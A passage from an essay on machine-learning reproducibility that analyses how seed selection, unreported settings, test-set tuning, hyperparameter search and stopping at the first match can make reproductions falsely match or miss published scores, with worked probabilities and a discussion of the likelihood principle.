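Over 1,000 repetitions, the new method came out better on a standard significance test 141 times without the privacy noise and 191 times at the strongest privacy setting. Bao and Bindschaedler would expect about 50 without any selection. A cruder rule, which checks only whether the two averages differ by more than their standard deviations combined, gave false positives between 345 and 402 times, but that rule has no fixed error rate.

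The standard deviation was 0.02 points without privacy noise and 0.23 at the strongest setting, yet the number of false wins was similar. Selecting the best three of ten runs raises the average by about 1.1 standard deviations, whatever the size of the standard deviation.

### When the authors reported their best run

If the authors ran ten seeds and reported the best, their published number should be about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's average, and a correct reproduction will usually score below it.

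Suppose the authors report the best of $k$ runs and the reproducer makes one faithful run. All $k+1$ runs come from the same distribution, so the reproducer's run is the highest only one time in $k+1$, whether or not that distribution is normal. If the authors chose from ten runs, a faithful reproduction falls short of the published number ten times in eleven.

Some authors have selected runs openly. Henderson and colleagues say that reporting only the top few of several runs was not uncommon in reinforcement learning, and *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) notes that several known codebases included code for finding the best seed. Selection can also be unintentional. Picard argues that authors who make many small changes to a model and keep the best-scoring version are searching for a lucky seed, even if the changes do nothing.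 Peer review may add to this by favouring the papers with the highest scores.

If selection of this kind is common, reproductions should tend to score worse than the originals. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (Belz, Shimorina and colleagues, 2021) compared 513 pairs of original and reproduced scores from attempts to repeat language-processing experiments under the same conditions. Only 77 pairs were identical. Of the 436 that differed, the reproduction was worse in 258, or 59.2%.

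Selection would shift the figure this way, but the effect is modest. If every author had reported the best of ten runs, the figure would be about 91%. It could be 59.2% if authors reported the best of ten for a little over a fifth of the scores and single runs for the rest. The evidence is also weaker than 436 pairs would suggest, because they come from 34 pairs of papers and scores from the same paper tend to rise and fall together.

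Belz and colleagues say it is unclear why reproductions tend to score lower. One rival explanation is that reproducers tune less. Authors may adjust a method for months, while one of the projects in the review allowed at most eight hours for each attempt. This explanation is most plausible where reproducers had to guess missing settings, and much less plausible where they reran the authors' code with the authors' settings. Mistakes in the reproductions would also tend to lower scores. But reproducers who kept working on low scores and accepted high ones would have removed part of the shortfall before anyone measured it.

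A better test would be to rerun the original code and settings with ten or more new seeds. If the average fell below the published number, less tuning by the reproducer couldn't explain the gap, which would suggest that the published number came from a lucky or selected run.

In the running example, selecting the best seed explains only part of the gap. If the true average is 83.6, the published 85.0 is 2.8 standard deviations above it, and about one run in 390 scores that high. The expected best of ten runs is 84.4, just over half of the way to 85.0. For 85.0 to be a typical best score, the authors would have had to try a few hundred seeds. A flaw such as choosing a checkpoint by its test score, perhaps combined with a good seed, is a more likely explanation.

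### Reaching 85.0 by changing only the seed

The reproducer can close the gap from the other side. Suppose their program is correct and averages 83.6. A match is any score from 84.7 to 85.3, which is between 2.2 and 3.4 standard deviations above the average. About 1.4% of runs land there. With $k$ seeds, the chance that at least one of them matches is

$$1 - (1 - 0.014)^k$$

which comes to 13% for ten seeds and about half for fifty. Picard's short runs took 30 seconds each, so with a model that small, fifty attempts would take 25 minutes.

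The chances depend heavily on the true average:

| Program's average over seeds | One run matches | At least one of ten | At least one of fifty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84.3 | 19% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| 83.6 | 1.4% | 13% | 49% |
| 83.0 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| 82.3 | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

Changing the seed alone can't realistically bring the program in the last row up to the published number. Its average is 83.0, the same as that of the version with only bug A in the previous section, and a reproducer would need about 2,000 runs for an even chance that at least one reaches the published number. Even that estimate is uncertain, because the normal distribution isn't a reliable guide so far from the average.

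A smaller spread between seeds, like a larger gap, makes a match by chance less likely. With a standard deviation of 0.2 points, as in Picard's longer runs, 84.7 is 5.5 standard deviations above 83.6, too far for a new seed to reach. With 1.5 points, the middle value for the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, about 10% of single runs would match, and at least one of ten runs would match about two times in three. Someone reproducing a very large experiment is also unlikely to try fifty seeds. The 3-billion-weight experiments in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining* used about a trillion tokens of text, and the researchers ran most configurations only once.

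A match found this way is easy to expose. If the reproducer runs the same program with one more seed, the score will most likely fall back to around 83.6.

Comparing averages is better, but it takes more runs than people usually make. In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) looked at a comparison of two training methods with two runs each. They estimate that it had about a 3% chance of establishing that the methods agreed to within 0.01 AUC. An 80% chance would have required twelve runs per method, even if the methods were exactly equal. By a similar calculation, someone whose program truly averages 85.0 would need about 25 runs for an 80% chance of showing that its average is within 0.3 points of 85.0. A larger test set reduces the noise from the choice of test examples, but, as Knopov and Shvai explain, only more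 runs reduce the noise from training.

### Can the seed be tuned like any other setting?

A reproducer could defend trying many seeds by arguing that the seed is just another hyperparameter. Bethard argues for this view and thinks researchers should choose the seed on validation data, as they do the learning rate. Someone who uses a single fixed seed will underestimate what the method can do. Of 85 language-processing papers that Bethard examined, 24 used a single fixed seed.

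According to Jordan's results, when a training method is stable, the seed that does best on the validation data will do no better than average on new data, so tuning the seed wastes computing time. When the method is unstable, as with BERT-large, some seeds do produce better models and the search is worthwhile. Seed tuning is not allowed in differentially private training, because the privacy guarantee depends on nobody choosing the noise.

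Even where Bethard is right, the argument covers only choosing a seed by its validation score. The test set plays no part in that choice, so the chosen model's test score is still a fair measurement. A reproducer who picks the seed whose test score is closest to the published 85.0 has based the choice on both the test set and the number they were supposed to check. They would pick a seed that scored 85.1 over one that scored 86.0, which makes no sense if the goal is a good model.

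If the authors tuned their seed on validation data, reproducing their result faithfully means trying the same number of seeds, picking the one with the best validation score, and reporting its test score whether or not it matches the published number. If the method is stable, both that score and the authors' should be close to the method's average test score, so tuning the seed on validation data would not explain the 1.4-point gap.

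Bethard also warns against varying only the seed when comparing two methods, because the resulting scores are a small, biased sample of those each method can produce. Many other settings, such as the learning rate and the data preparation, can also vary, and a reproducer often has to guess them.

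## How many choices a paper leaves open

Suppose the paper in the running example gives the model, the dataset and the starting learning rate, but not whether the learning rate falls during training, how the authors resized the photographs or which checkpoint they tested. The reproducer has to make all three choices. Each has several reasonable options, and any of the choices could change the score by more than a new seed does.

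### Flexible analysis in psychology

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) called decisions like these researcher degrees of freedom. They were writing about psychologists, who decide which measurements to analyse, which participants to leave out and when to stop collecting data, while looking for a statistically significant result. By convention, a result is significant if it would turn up less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. In about 30 articles, Simmons and colleagues found that some authors discarded reaction times above one second as too slow, while others allowed up to five. None of these cut-offs is necessarily wrong, so a researcher can justify whichever one gives a significant result.

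Simmons and colleagues simulated experiments with no real effect. Choosing between two outcome measures and their average raised the false positive rate from 5% to 9.5%. Adding participants when the first test failed gave 7.7%, choosing whether and how to account for gender gave 11.7%, and choosing whether to drop one of three conditions gave 12.6%. Combining all four choices gave a significant result in 60.7% of the simulations. In a real experiment, they also got the impossible result that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" makes students nearly a year and a half younger. Wicherts, Veldkamp and colleagues (2016), in *Degrees of Freedom in Planning, Running, Analyzing, and Reporting Psychological Studies*, later listed 34 choices of this kind.

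A researcher can have this problem without trying several analyses. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, describe a researcher who runs one test but would have run another if the data had been different. They write the test as $T(y;\varphi(y))$, where $y$ is the data and $\varphi(y)$ is the researcher's choices, which depend on the data. They think researchers usually work this way, and that this explains why people who remember doing only one analysis feel wrongly accused of fishing for results.

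The same thing can easily happen in a reproduction. After scoring 83.6, the reproducer rereads the paper, notices that the model was trained "until convergence", and decides that this probably means longer than they had assumed. They train for longer, get 84.8 and stop. They tried only one alternative, and for a sensible reason, but if the first run had scored 86.4, they might have taken the same phrase as a reason to train for less time.

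### Aiming at a number

Matching a published number is harder than reaching significance in one way. Any sufficiently strong result is significant, but a match in the running example has to fall within a 0.6-point window, and a setting that raises the score by 3 points overshoots it.

On the other hand, the reproducer has better guidance, because every run shows how far the score is from the published number and whether it is above or below. If two settings differ by 0.6 points on average and the standard deviation across seeds is 0.5, one run of each will rank them correctly about 80% of the time. The reproducer can also get new data by starting another run, whereas a psychologist has to recruit more people.

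### Gaps and contradictions between papers and code

Recent audits suggest that reproducers often have many decisions to make. Iversen and colleagues could retrieve code for 87 NeurIPS papers. The median paper had seven discrepancies, and their AI agent rated 388 of the 609 total discrepancies as medium or high severity. Only 8% of papers had code that the agent identified as producing every result it traced.

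Wang and colleagues had agents compare 36 ICML papers with the released code and recorded 238 contradictions. This total is approximate because no human validated the full set. Hyperparameters and the training objective accounted for 41 each, data for 40, the model's architecture for 33 and the evaluation procedure for 30. One paper gives a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, but its training scripts and 171 saved configuration files use $10^{-3}$. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from the mismatch alone how much it changes the final score.

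At each contradiction, the reproducer can follow the paper, as Wang and colleagues do, or the code, because it presumably produced the published numbers. The average is between six and seven contradictions per paper, and six independent two-way choices allow 64 versions of the experiment. Many of these choices won't affect the result of interest, but the reproducer may not know which ones.

These counts mostly leave out details that neither the paper nor the code settles. The instructions in *SciCoQA* (2026), a project on detecting paper–code mismatches, exclude missing hyperparameters. They also exclude hyperparameters that differ between paper and code, because users can usually change these easily. That makes sense when looking for mistakes in a method, but easily changed settings are the ones a reproducer would adjust after missing the published number.

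Missing details also make honest reproductions fail. Fostiropoulos, Brown and Itti (2023), in *Reproducibility Requires Consolidated Artifacts*, examined 142 reproductions published in the journal ReScience C. About 81% succeeded, and the failures were about 20% more likely to involve missing hyperparameter details. It is impossible to tell from their figures how many of the successes came from guessing the missing values until the score looked right. Missing details make a correct number harder to match on the first attempt, and they also leave more settings to try until an incorrect number is matched.

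### What individual choices are worth

PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017, became popular as a simpler replacement for the older TRPO, and most people credited its success to a new way of limiting how far each update can change the program's behaviour. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, 2020) found nine further details in the standard code that the PPO paper barely described or left out. For example, the code rescales the rewards, normalises the inputs, uses special starting weights and, on some tasks, gradually lowers the learning rate.

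Engstrom and colleagues tested four of PPO's implementation details in all 16 combinations on two simulated walking robots, choosing the best learning rate for each combination and training with five seeds. Reward scaling, the method of setting the starting weights, and lowering the learning rate during training each made a significant difference, and the program needed all three to reach the highest reward. Adding or removing such details in both PPO and TRPO changed the results more than switching between the two algorithms did. Someone who carefully built PPO from its paper would therefore have missed much of what made it work, even with the paper's clipped objective in place.

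Other choices come after training. To score a language model on a test, a program usually has to extract the model's answer from its output. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the same saved outputs scored from 54.59% to 90.37%, depending on which of three extraction rules the program used. Scores also depend on the prompt and the scoring method. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, the same model scored 75.80% with a conventional setup and 21.10% when the scoring program looked for the answer letter in a position where the prompt format didn't reliably put it.

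| Choice | Alternatives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size (examples per weight update) and learning rate | 32 and 0.00063, or 8 and 0.00058 | Error of 0.153 or 0.130 on one task, 0.505 or 0.412 on another |
| Data preparation | All validation images labelled as one class, or labelled correctly | Loss of 8.90 or 2.29 |
| Combining four distances into one figure | Sum or average | 60 or 15 |
| Answer extraction | Three rules applied to the same outputs | 54.6% to 90.4% |
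| Prompt format and scoring method | Mismatched or conventional | 21.1% or 75.8% |

The first three rows come from Wang and colleagues' case studies, and the last two from *Inference for Reasoning Models*. The case studies compare individual attempts, so chance may explain part of the difference in the first row.

Several of these effects are too large to help someone who wants to move a score by 1.4 points, and some of the alternatives are mistakes. MMLU questions have four options, so a score of 21% is worse than guessing and would lead most people to check the scoring program. Other recent audits describe similar errors. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) traces a 48-point gap on a cybersecurity test to a program that took the first answer letter in a model's explanation as the model's final answer. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), accuracy on a set of science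 questions collapsed because the prompt asked models to reason first, while the scoring program read only the first character. The pattern matcher in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) once extracted the letter W, which wasn't one of the options.

The subtler choices are more dangerous because a reasonable person could go either way. One is whether a correct answer in the wrong format counts as correct, so *OpenTWBench* reports both a strict and a lenient score. Another is whether to give partial credit. Some questions on a cybersecurity test have several right answers. The models in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* gave only one answer to between 10% and 33% of these questions and got no credit for them, even when that answer was one of the right ones. A reproducer who gave partial credit could gain several points without retraining.

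The effect of library versions is harder to measure. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, an agent couldn't install compatible versions of the software and got no result. In a later session with instructions for installing the right versions, an agent got 51.61 where the paper had 51.6. Incompatible versions kept the program from running in this case, but an upgrade can also change a default setting without anyone noticing.

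### How far retuning moved old baselines

Together, setup choices can change a score by much more than the differences that papers report between methods. Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019), in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, studied MovieLens 10M, a set of ten million film ratings that researchers use to compare recommendation methods. The score is the typical error in predicting a rating, so lower is better.

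Papers over five years reported that new methods had steadily lowered the error on this dataset from 0.7815 to 0.7634. All of them clearly beat Bayesian matrix factorisation, an older method with a reported error of 0.8197. Rendle and colleagues set up the older method carefully and got 0.7633, level with the best new method. This improvement of 0.056 was about three times the progress reported between the new methods. They also got an error of 0.7720 with a simpler form of matrix factorisation, which earlier papers had reported under two names with errors of 0.8256 and 0.803.

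Neither statistical tests nor hyperparameter searches had exposed the problem. One paper reported a standard deviation of only 0.0004 for the old Bayesian method, because repeating a badly configured program gives consistently bad results. Rendle and colleagues suspect that searches often cover the wrong range, and that researchers overlook steps an expert would consider too obvious to write down, such as shuffling the training data or centring it around zero.

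These authors had little reason to make a rival's method look good, so their numbers may reflect neglect more than what a determined reproducer could achieve. Part of the gain also came from a larger model. But the example shows that one method's scores on one dataset can span a range more than a hundred times its standard deviation between runs. Someone who believed the old 0.8197 could almost certainly have reproduced it by configuring the method equally badly.

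### Choosing settings on the test set

Researchers commonly choose hyperparameters by their test scores, although this breaks a textbook rule. One reason is that the test answers for some popular benchmarks are secret, so researchers use the validation set both to choose hyperparameters and to report results. An official example program for PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, evaluates the model on the validation set after every pass through the training data and keeps the best checkpoint. Researchers often report that checkpoint's score on the same data.

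Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much tuning on the test set inflates accuracy. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks. For each type of model, they split the data at random 30 times and trained 30 versions with random settings on each split. They then compared the test scores of the version that did best on the validation set and the version that did best on the test set.

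| Benchmark | Average gain from choosing on the test set |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.08 to 0.18 points |
| MNIST-1D (simplified artificial digits) | 0.72 to 1.56 points |
| MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same thing) | 0.99 to 1.58 points |

The gain was small on CIFAR-10 largely because the same version scored best on both sets nearly half the time. On MRPC, where the test sets are small and fine-tuning is noisy, this happened in only about one in eight cases. When all the models got the same treatment, choosing on the test set almost never changed their ranking and never changed which came first.

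Fregonara and colleagues conclude that the practice is much less harmful than its reputation suggests and that researchers should feel able to admit to it. Their result applies to a modest random search that doesn't learn from earlier scores. They expect that people who adjust settings by hand, using each test score to decide what to try next, could inflate accuracy more. They also measured only single searches, while a popular test set may be used in thousands.

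If the photographs in the running example resemble CIFAR-10, choosing settings on the test set is less likely to explain the 1.4-point gap. It would rarely add that much, because 1.4 points is nearly eight times the largest average gain on CIFAR-10. On a small, noisy benchmark like MRPC, the same practice could explain a gap of that size.

The finding is less reassuring about reproducers. Fregonara and colleagues compare two winners, both usually good models, but a reproducer looking for 85.0 needs only a version that happens to score close to it. If 30 settings gave scores spread evenly between 80 and 86, about three would match the published number. Choosing the closest score can exploit any part of that range, while choosing the highest test score can exploit only the top.

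### The demon that runs and erases searches

Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, worked out a formal test for whether a conclusion depends on how researchers searched for hyperparameter settings. A search procedure takes a range of settings and a seed, trains models with various settings from the range, and returns the best settings and a log. The log records everything needed to repeat the search, including the code, the seed, the settings, the results and the time it took. Researchers then draw a conclusion from one or more logs, such as "method J beats method K". They have to choose the range before the search, and often do so by rule of thumb.

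Cooper and colleagues trained VGG16, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with different optimisers, the algorithms that decide how far to shift each weight during training. They compared two standard optimisers with Adam, which adapts the size of the shift separately for each weight. They first repeated a published comparison that varied the learning rate and left Adam's other settings at their defaults, and Adam did worse. Once they also varied $\epsilon$, a tiny number that normally only prevents division by zero, Adam did as well as the others. Significance tests would not have revealed that the result depended on the search range, because they treat that range as fixed.

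The best values of $\epsilon$ were above $10^{10}$. A value that large makes the adaptive part of Adam's formula negligible, so the wider search had more or less turned Adam into a competing optimizer. It is debatable whether the result still counts as Adam, and a researcher could defend either search range.

To cover every way a search could mislead, Cooper and colleagues imagine a demon. At each step it may run another search with any permitted range and seed, erase any of the logs, or stop and hand over what remains. It can't predict which random numbers a seed will produce, so it may have to keep running searches until it gets the result it wants. They write $\Diamond_t\,p$ if the demon has a strategy that is certain to bring about $p$ in an average time of at most $t$, and $\mathcal{B}p$ if the researcher concludes $p$. A way of drawing conclusions is safe from deception if

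$$\neg(\Diamond_t\,\mathcal{B}p \;\wedge\; \Diamond_t\,\mathcal{B}\neg p)$$

A comparison passes the test only if the demon can't make the researcher conclude $p$ with one strategy and the opposite with another, within the same time limit. The optimiser comparison fails this test.

A researcher can always pass the test by being sceptical enough. They accept $p$ only if the logs support it and the demon could not, within time $t$, have produced logs supporting the opposite. The demon can't make this researcher accept both $p$ and its opposite, because it would have to produce logs supporting the opposite, and the researcher accepts $p$ only if the demon can't do that.

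It is usually impractical to work out everything a demon could do, so Cooper and colleagues also give a version for random search. The researcher makes $K \times R$ training runs with random settings, divides them into $R$ groups of $K$, and accepts only conclusions that every group supports. Their theorem guarantees that this is safe if

$$R \ge \sqrt{\frac{t\,e^{\gamma K}}{K}}$$

Here $\gamma$ limits how much the permitted searches can differ. No permitted search may be more than $e^{\gamma}$ times as likely as another to try any given setting.

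If we measure time in training runs and take $K = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the researcher needs 17 groups, or 170 runs, to be safe from a demon with 1,000 runs, and 1,650 runs to be safe from a demon with 100,000. The method is attractive because the number of runs the researcher needs grows much more slowly than the number the demon has. But the number needed rises steeply with $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 1$, the researcher needs 14,850 runs to be safe from a demon with 1,000.

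The theorem guarantees consistent conclusions within a time limit, but Cooper and colleagues note that those conclusions could still be false. A bug that affects every run, for example, would affect every group. The theorem also doesn't cover the VGG16 reversal. A search that leaves $\epsilon$ at its default and one that tries only values above $10^{10}$ have no settings in common, so no value of $\gamma$ allows both. Researchers still have to choose a sensible range first, as Cooper and colleagues did with a preliminary search.

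They then applied a looser version of the defence to the optimisers, repeatedly drawing 11 of their logs and taking the majority conclusion. In 78.8% of the draws, the majority conclusion was that standard SGD, one of the two rivals, does not beat Adam. A researcher who requires 75% agreement would accept this, but one who requires 80% would conclude nothing.

Cooper and colleagues were writing about comparisons between methods, but a reproducer who tries many versions, deletes the failures and publishes the match is doing what their demon does. A reader who accepts a single log as settling whether the published number holds up learns very little from it, because the same reproducer could have supplied a log with a match or a log with a miss.

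### Can a reproducer hit almost any number?

In the running example, a correct program averages 83.6 and only 1.4% of runs match the published 85.0. Now suppose the paper doesn't mention how the learning rate changes during training, and that a reasonable alternative to the authors' schedule raises the average by 0.6 points, to 84.2. The lower edge of the matching range is now one standard deviation above the average, where before it was 2.2. The chance that a run matches rises to 14%, and the chance that at least one of ten seeds matches is

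$$1 - (1 - 0.145)^{10} \approx 0.79$$

Without the free choice, it was 13%. If the reproducer doesn't know which schedule is better and runs each with five seeds, the chance is still 57%.

More open choices can raise the score further. Suppose a paper leaves five choices open. Two would only lower the score, and the other three would raise it by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 points. If the effects are additive, a reproducer who keeps those three raises the program's average by 1.0 point, to 84.6.

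| Free choices used | Program's average | One run matches | At least one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6 | 1.4% | 13% |
| One, worth 0.6 | 84.2 | 14% | 79% |
| Three, worth 1.0 together | 84.6 | 34% | 98% |

No version of this program has a true average within 0.3 points of 85.0, but the reproducer is nearly certain to find a match in ten runs. The authors' configuration still averages 83.6, so finding a match doesn't make the published number any less wrong.

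Someone with enough patience can reproduce almost any result worse than a method's best, because there are countless ways to make a program slightly worse. Better results are harder to reach. In the Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict film ratings that ran for about three years, many teams worked on plain matrix factorisation and lowered its error from about 0.94 to 0.8985. The winners reached 0.8554, but only by combining hundreds of models. Most teams eventually moved on to richer methods, so 0.8985 may not be the plain method's limit, but tuning does not seem to have brought it anywhere near the winning score.

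If a published number is too high by a point or two, there is a real risk that a reproduction will falsely match it. A false match is fairly unlikely when the number is ten points too high, unless the reproducer leaks test data or changes how the program scores answers. People are also most likely to blame small gaps on an unreported detail.

Papers with many results are harder to match this way, at least if the reproducer has to use the same settings throughout, because a schedule that helps on one dataset may hurt on another. Even if the schedule helps on every dataset, one run on each of three datasets would match all three published numbers only 0.3% of the time, assuming the same 14% chance for each. But a reproducer who runs ten seeds per dataset and keeps the closest score for each would match all three about half the time.

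## Stopping at the first match

With enough seeds and settings to try, a reproducer can carry on more or less indefinitely, so what they report depends partly on when they stop. Stopping at a match means ending the search for errors or better settings because the result has come within tolerance of the target. If $Y_n$ is the score from attempt $n$ in the running example, the reproducer stops at attempt

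$$N = \min\{n : |Y_n - 85.0| \le 0.3\}$$

The reproducer ends this search only when a score matches the published number. They keep going after 83.6, 84.1 or 86.2, and they would never report a failed reproduction, however far off a score was.

A reproducer with a fixed plan might decide beforehand to make ten runs, make all ten whatever the early ones score, and report every score. A fixed budget can work in the same way if the reproducer uses all of it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) trained each type of probe (a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity) with 100 seeds, chose the seed with the lowest validation loss, and reported that seed's test loss, even though another seed often did much better on the test set. A budget of hours is weaker protection. It limits how many attempts someone can make, but a person with 40 hours can still stop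 in the third hour because the number matches the published one.

As with seeds, the chance of at least one match in $K$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$, where $p$ is the chance that a single attempt matches. For any $p$ above zero, this approaches 1 as $K$ grows, so someone who keeps trying until they get a match will eventually get one even if the published number is wrong, though it will take more attempts.

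### What a match is worth

To see how much a match should raise our confidence in the published number, we can compare two hypotheses, assuming for now that the reproducer's program is correct. If the published number is right, the method averages 85.0. The matching range then extends 0.6 standard deviations either side of the average, and 45.15% of runs land in it. If the published number is inflated and the method averages 83.6, only 1.357% of runs match (the 1.4% from earlier, before rounding).

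Suppose the first run matches. The likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{0.4515}{0.01357} \approx 33$$

That is strong evidence. A reader who thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now be 97% confident in the published number.

Now suppose the reproducer was willing to try ten seeds, and the reader learns only that one of them matched. The probability of this is $1-0.5485^{10} = 0.998$ if the published number is right and $1-0.98643^{10} = 0.128$ if it is inflated:

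$$\frac{0.998}{0.128} \approx 7.8$$

Finally, suppose that if all ten seeds miss, the reproducer makes one favourable change, such as the learning-rate schedule that raises the average by 0.6 points, and tries ten more. If the published number is inflated, the first ten runs all miss with probability 0.872. The program then averages 84.2, and ten more runs all miss with probability 0.209. The chance of a match somewhere is

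$$1 - 0.872 \times 0.209 = 0.818$$

If the published number is right, the reproducer almost certainly matched it within the first ten runs, so the probability of a match is close to 1 whatever the change does. The ratio is $1/0.818$, or about 1.2.

| What the reader learns | Probability if right | Probability if inflated | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first run matched | 45% | 1.4% | 33 | 97% |
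| One of up to ten seeds matched | 99.8% | 13% | 7.8 | 89% |
| A match within ten seeds, or ten more after a favourable change | Nearly 100% | 82% | 1.2 | 55% |

From the first row to the last, the extra attempts slightly more than double the chance of matching a correct number but raise the chance of matching an inflated one about sixtyfold. The final report could give a score of 85.0 in all three cases.

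These figures depend on how inflated the published number is. If the method's true average is 84.3, a single run matches 19% of the time, and even a match on the first run has a likelihood ratio of only 2.4. A match is therefore always weak evidence against a small exaggeration, and stopping at the first match makes it weak evidence against a large one too.

### Optional stopping in statistics

Statisticians have known about a version of this problem for a long time. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, imagined an unscrupulous experimenter who wants a statistician to reject a true hypothesis. The observations are normally distributed with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The statistician will conclude that the average is above zero if the sum of $n$ observations satisfies

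$$S_n > a\sqrt{n}$$

With $a = 3.09$ and a fixed $n$, this mistake happens about once in a thousand experiments. But an experimenter who checks after every observation and stops as soon as the inequality holds is certain to make the mistake eventually, however large $a$ is. Robbins suggested fixing the sample size in advance, or at least agreeing on a minimum and a maximum. He also pointed out that the mistake can happen without any intent to deceive, since the experimenter and the statistician are "often the same person".

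The experimenter may have to wait an extremely long time, so later researchers examined how much a realistic number of checks raises the false positive rate. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that in one medical trial scenario, ten unadjusted checks raise a 5% false positive rate to nearly 20%. In a simulation in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), 100 checks raised it to 37.6%.

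A reproducer who tries new seeds is more likely to get a false positive than these experimenters, for the same number of tries. Successive checks in a trial share most of their data, so a trial that looks unpromising at the fifth check will probably look unpromising at the sixth, whereas each new seed gives an independent result. Ten independent tests at the 5% level give at least one false positive 40% of the time, twice McPherson's figure, and 100 tests give at least one over 99% of the time.

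Trial statisticians allow early stopping, but they plan the checks and make each one stricter. In McPherson's scenario, a significance threshold of 1.07% at each check brought the overall false-positive rate back to 5%. A reproducer could similarly narrow the tolerance. With ten seeds and a tolerance of 0.03 points, a program that averages 83.6 would match about 1% of the time, but one that averages 85.0 would match only 39% of the time. The reproducer would therefore fail to reproduce correct results much more often.

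### Is the stopping rule irrelevant?

A serious objection comes from the many statisticians, mostly Bayesians, who think an experimenter's reason for stopping has no bearing on what the data show. Berger and Wolpert (1988) derive this from the likelihood principle, which holds that all the evidence an experiment provides about a set of hypotheses is in the probabilities those hypotheses give to the data actually observed. What the experimenter would have done with different data is therefore irrelevant. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian statistics, thought the idea a scandal when he first heard it in 1952, but ten years later he could scarcely believe that anyone resisted it.

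Mayo (2025) argues in *Error statistics doesn't blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)* that likelihood ratios measure only how well each hypothesis fits the data and leave out how reliable the method was. If a researcher tested repeatedly until they found something, she wants the reported error rate to reflect every test up to that point.

On the narrow mathematical point, the objectors are right. Suppose a reproducer reports three runs: miss, miss, match. Whether they planned exactly three runs or stopped at the first match, the probability of this sequence is $(1-p)^2p$, so the likelihood ratio is the same:

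$$\frac{0.5485^2 \times 0.4515}{0.98643^2 \times 0.01357} \approx 10$$

*Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) proves in a much more general setting that the odds between two hypotheses, given the full data, don't depend on the stopping rule.

But the likelihood principle applies to all the data, and the reproducer in our example throws most of it away. Each miss multiplies the likelihood ratio by $0.5485/0.98643$, or about 0.556, so if the first match comes on run $k$, the full record is worth

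$$33 \times 0.556^{\,k-1}$$

The ratio falls to about 1 by the seventh run. If nine runs miss and the tenth matches, it is 0.17, so the record favours the inflated hypothesis by about six to one. A reproducer who publishes only the tenth run makes evidence against the published number look like strong evidence for it.

The reader of such a report has observed only that a match turned up somewhere in the search. A Bayesian who accepts the likelihood principle should therefore use the probability of that observation, $1-(1-p)^K$, and will get 7.8 for ten seeds, as before. The calculation doesn't assume that stopping rules matter in themselves, but it requires $K$, which a report of a single successful run leaves out.

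Berger and Wolpert insist that the data should include all the available observational information. In one of their examples, a coin is slightly biased one way or the other. Observations arrive about once a second if the bias is one way, and about once an hour if it is the other. The experimenter stops at the first observation after a minute has passed. Whether sixty observations took a minute or two and a half days is strong evidence of which way the coin is biased, so leaving out the time would ruin the analysis. Leaving out the number of attempts similarly ruins the analysis of a match. *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) quotes a similar rule from a standard Bayesian textbook, that the observed data should include information on how the values arose.

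Leaving out the first run looks worse when judged by the scores themselves than by a count of misses. A score of 83.6 is 2.8 standard deviations below 85.0, so it is $e^{2.8^2/2}$, or about 50, times as probable if the method averages 83.6 as it is if the method averages 85.0. A later score of exactly 85.0 is about 50 times as probable if the method averages 85.0 as it is if the method averages 83.6. Someone who got 83.6, changed the seed, got 85.0 and reported both would therefore have no evidence favoring either average. Leaving out the first run is fair only if something other than its score was wrong with it.

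Nicebread's *Optional stopping does not bias parameter estimates (if done correctly)*, a post on a statistics blog, uses a simulation to separate the effects of early stopping from those of selective reporting. Ten thousand simulated researchers measure the lead in a city's tap water. The true average is 3.00, and they stop early if a test finds the average significantly below the safe level of 2.7. Only about 11% get that result. The combined estimate, with larger samples given more weight, is 3.00 when everyone reports but 1.71 when only those 11% do. Even with fixed sample sizes, publishing only the results below the safe level lowers the estimate to 2.55.

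A reproducer who keeps every result can stop at any time without much risk of misleading anyone. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, explain why in terms of betting. A gambler starts with $1 and bets against a hypothesis at odds that would be fair if it were true, reinvesting everything each time. If the hypothesis is true, the chance that the gambler's capital ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$, no matter how long the game lasts. In our example, the gambler bets against the hypothesis that the published number is inflated. A match multiplies the capital by 33 and a miss multiplies it by 0.556. If the number is inflated, the capital has at most a 3% chance of ever reaching $33. But a gambler who counts only the winning bets is certain to reach $33 eventually, even if the number is inflated.

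*Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) disagrees, arguing that the relevant error rate is that of the inference a researcher reports, excluding unreported tests. It adds that earlier non-significant results may not be disconfirming evidence, because failing to find an effect is different from showing there isn't one. Whatever its merits in psychology, this argument doesn't carry over well to reproductions, because a faithful run that scores 83.6 measures the disputed score and is evidence against 85.0.

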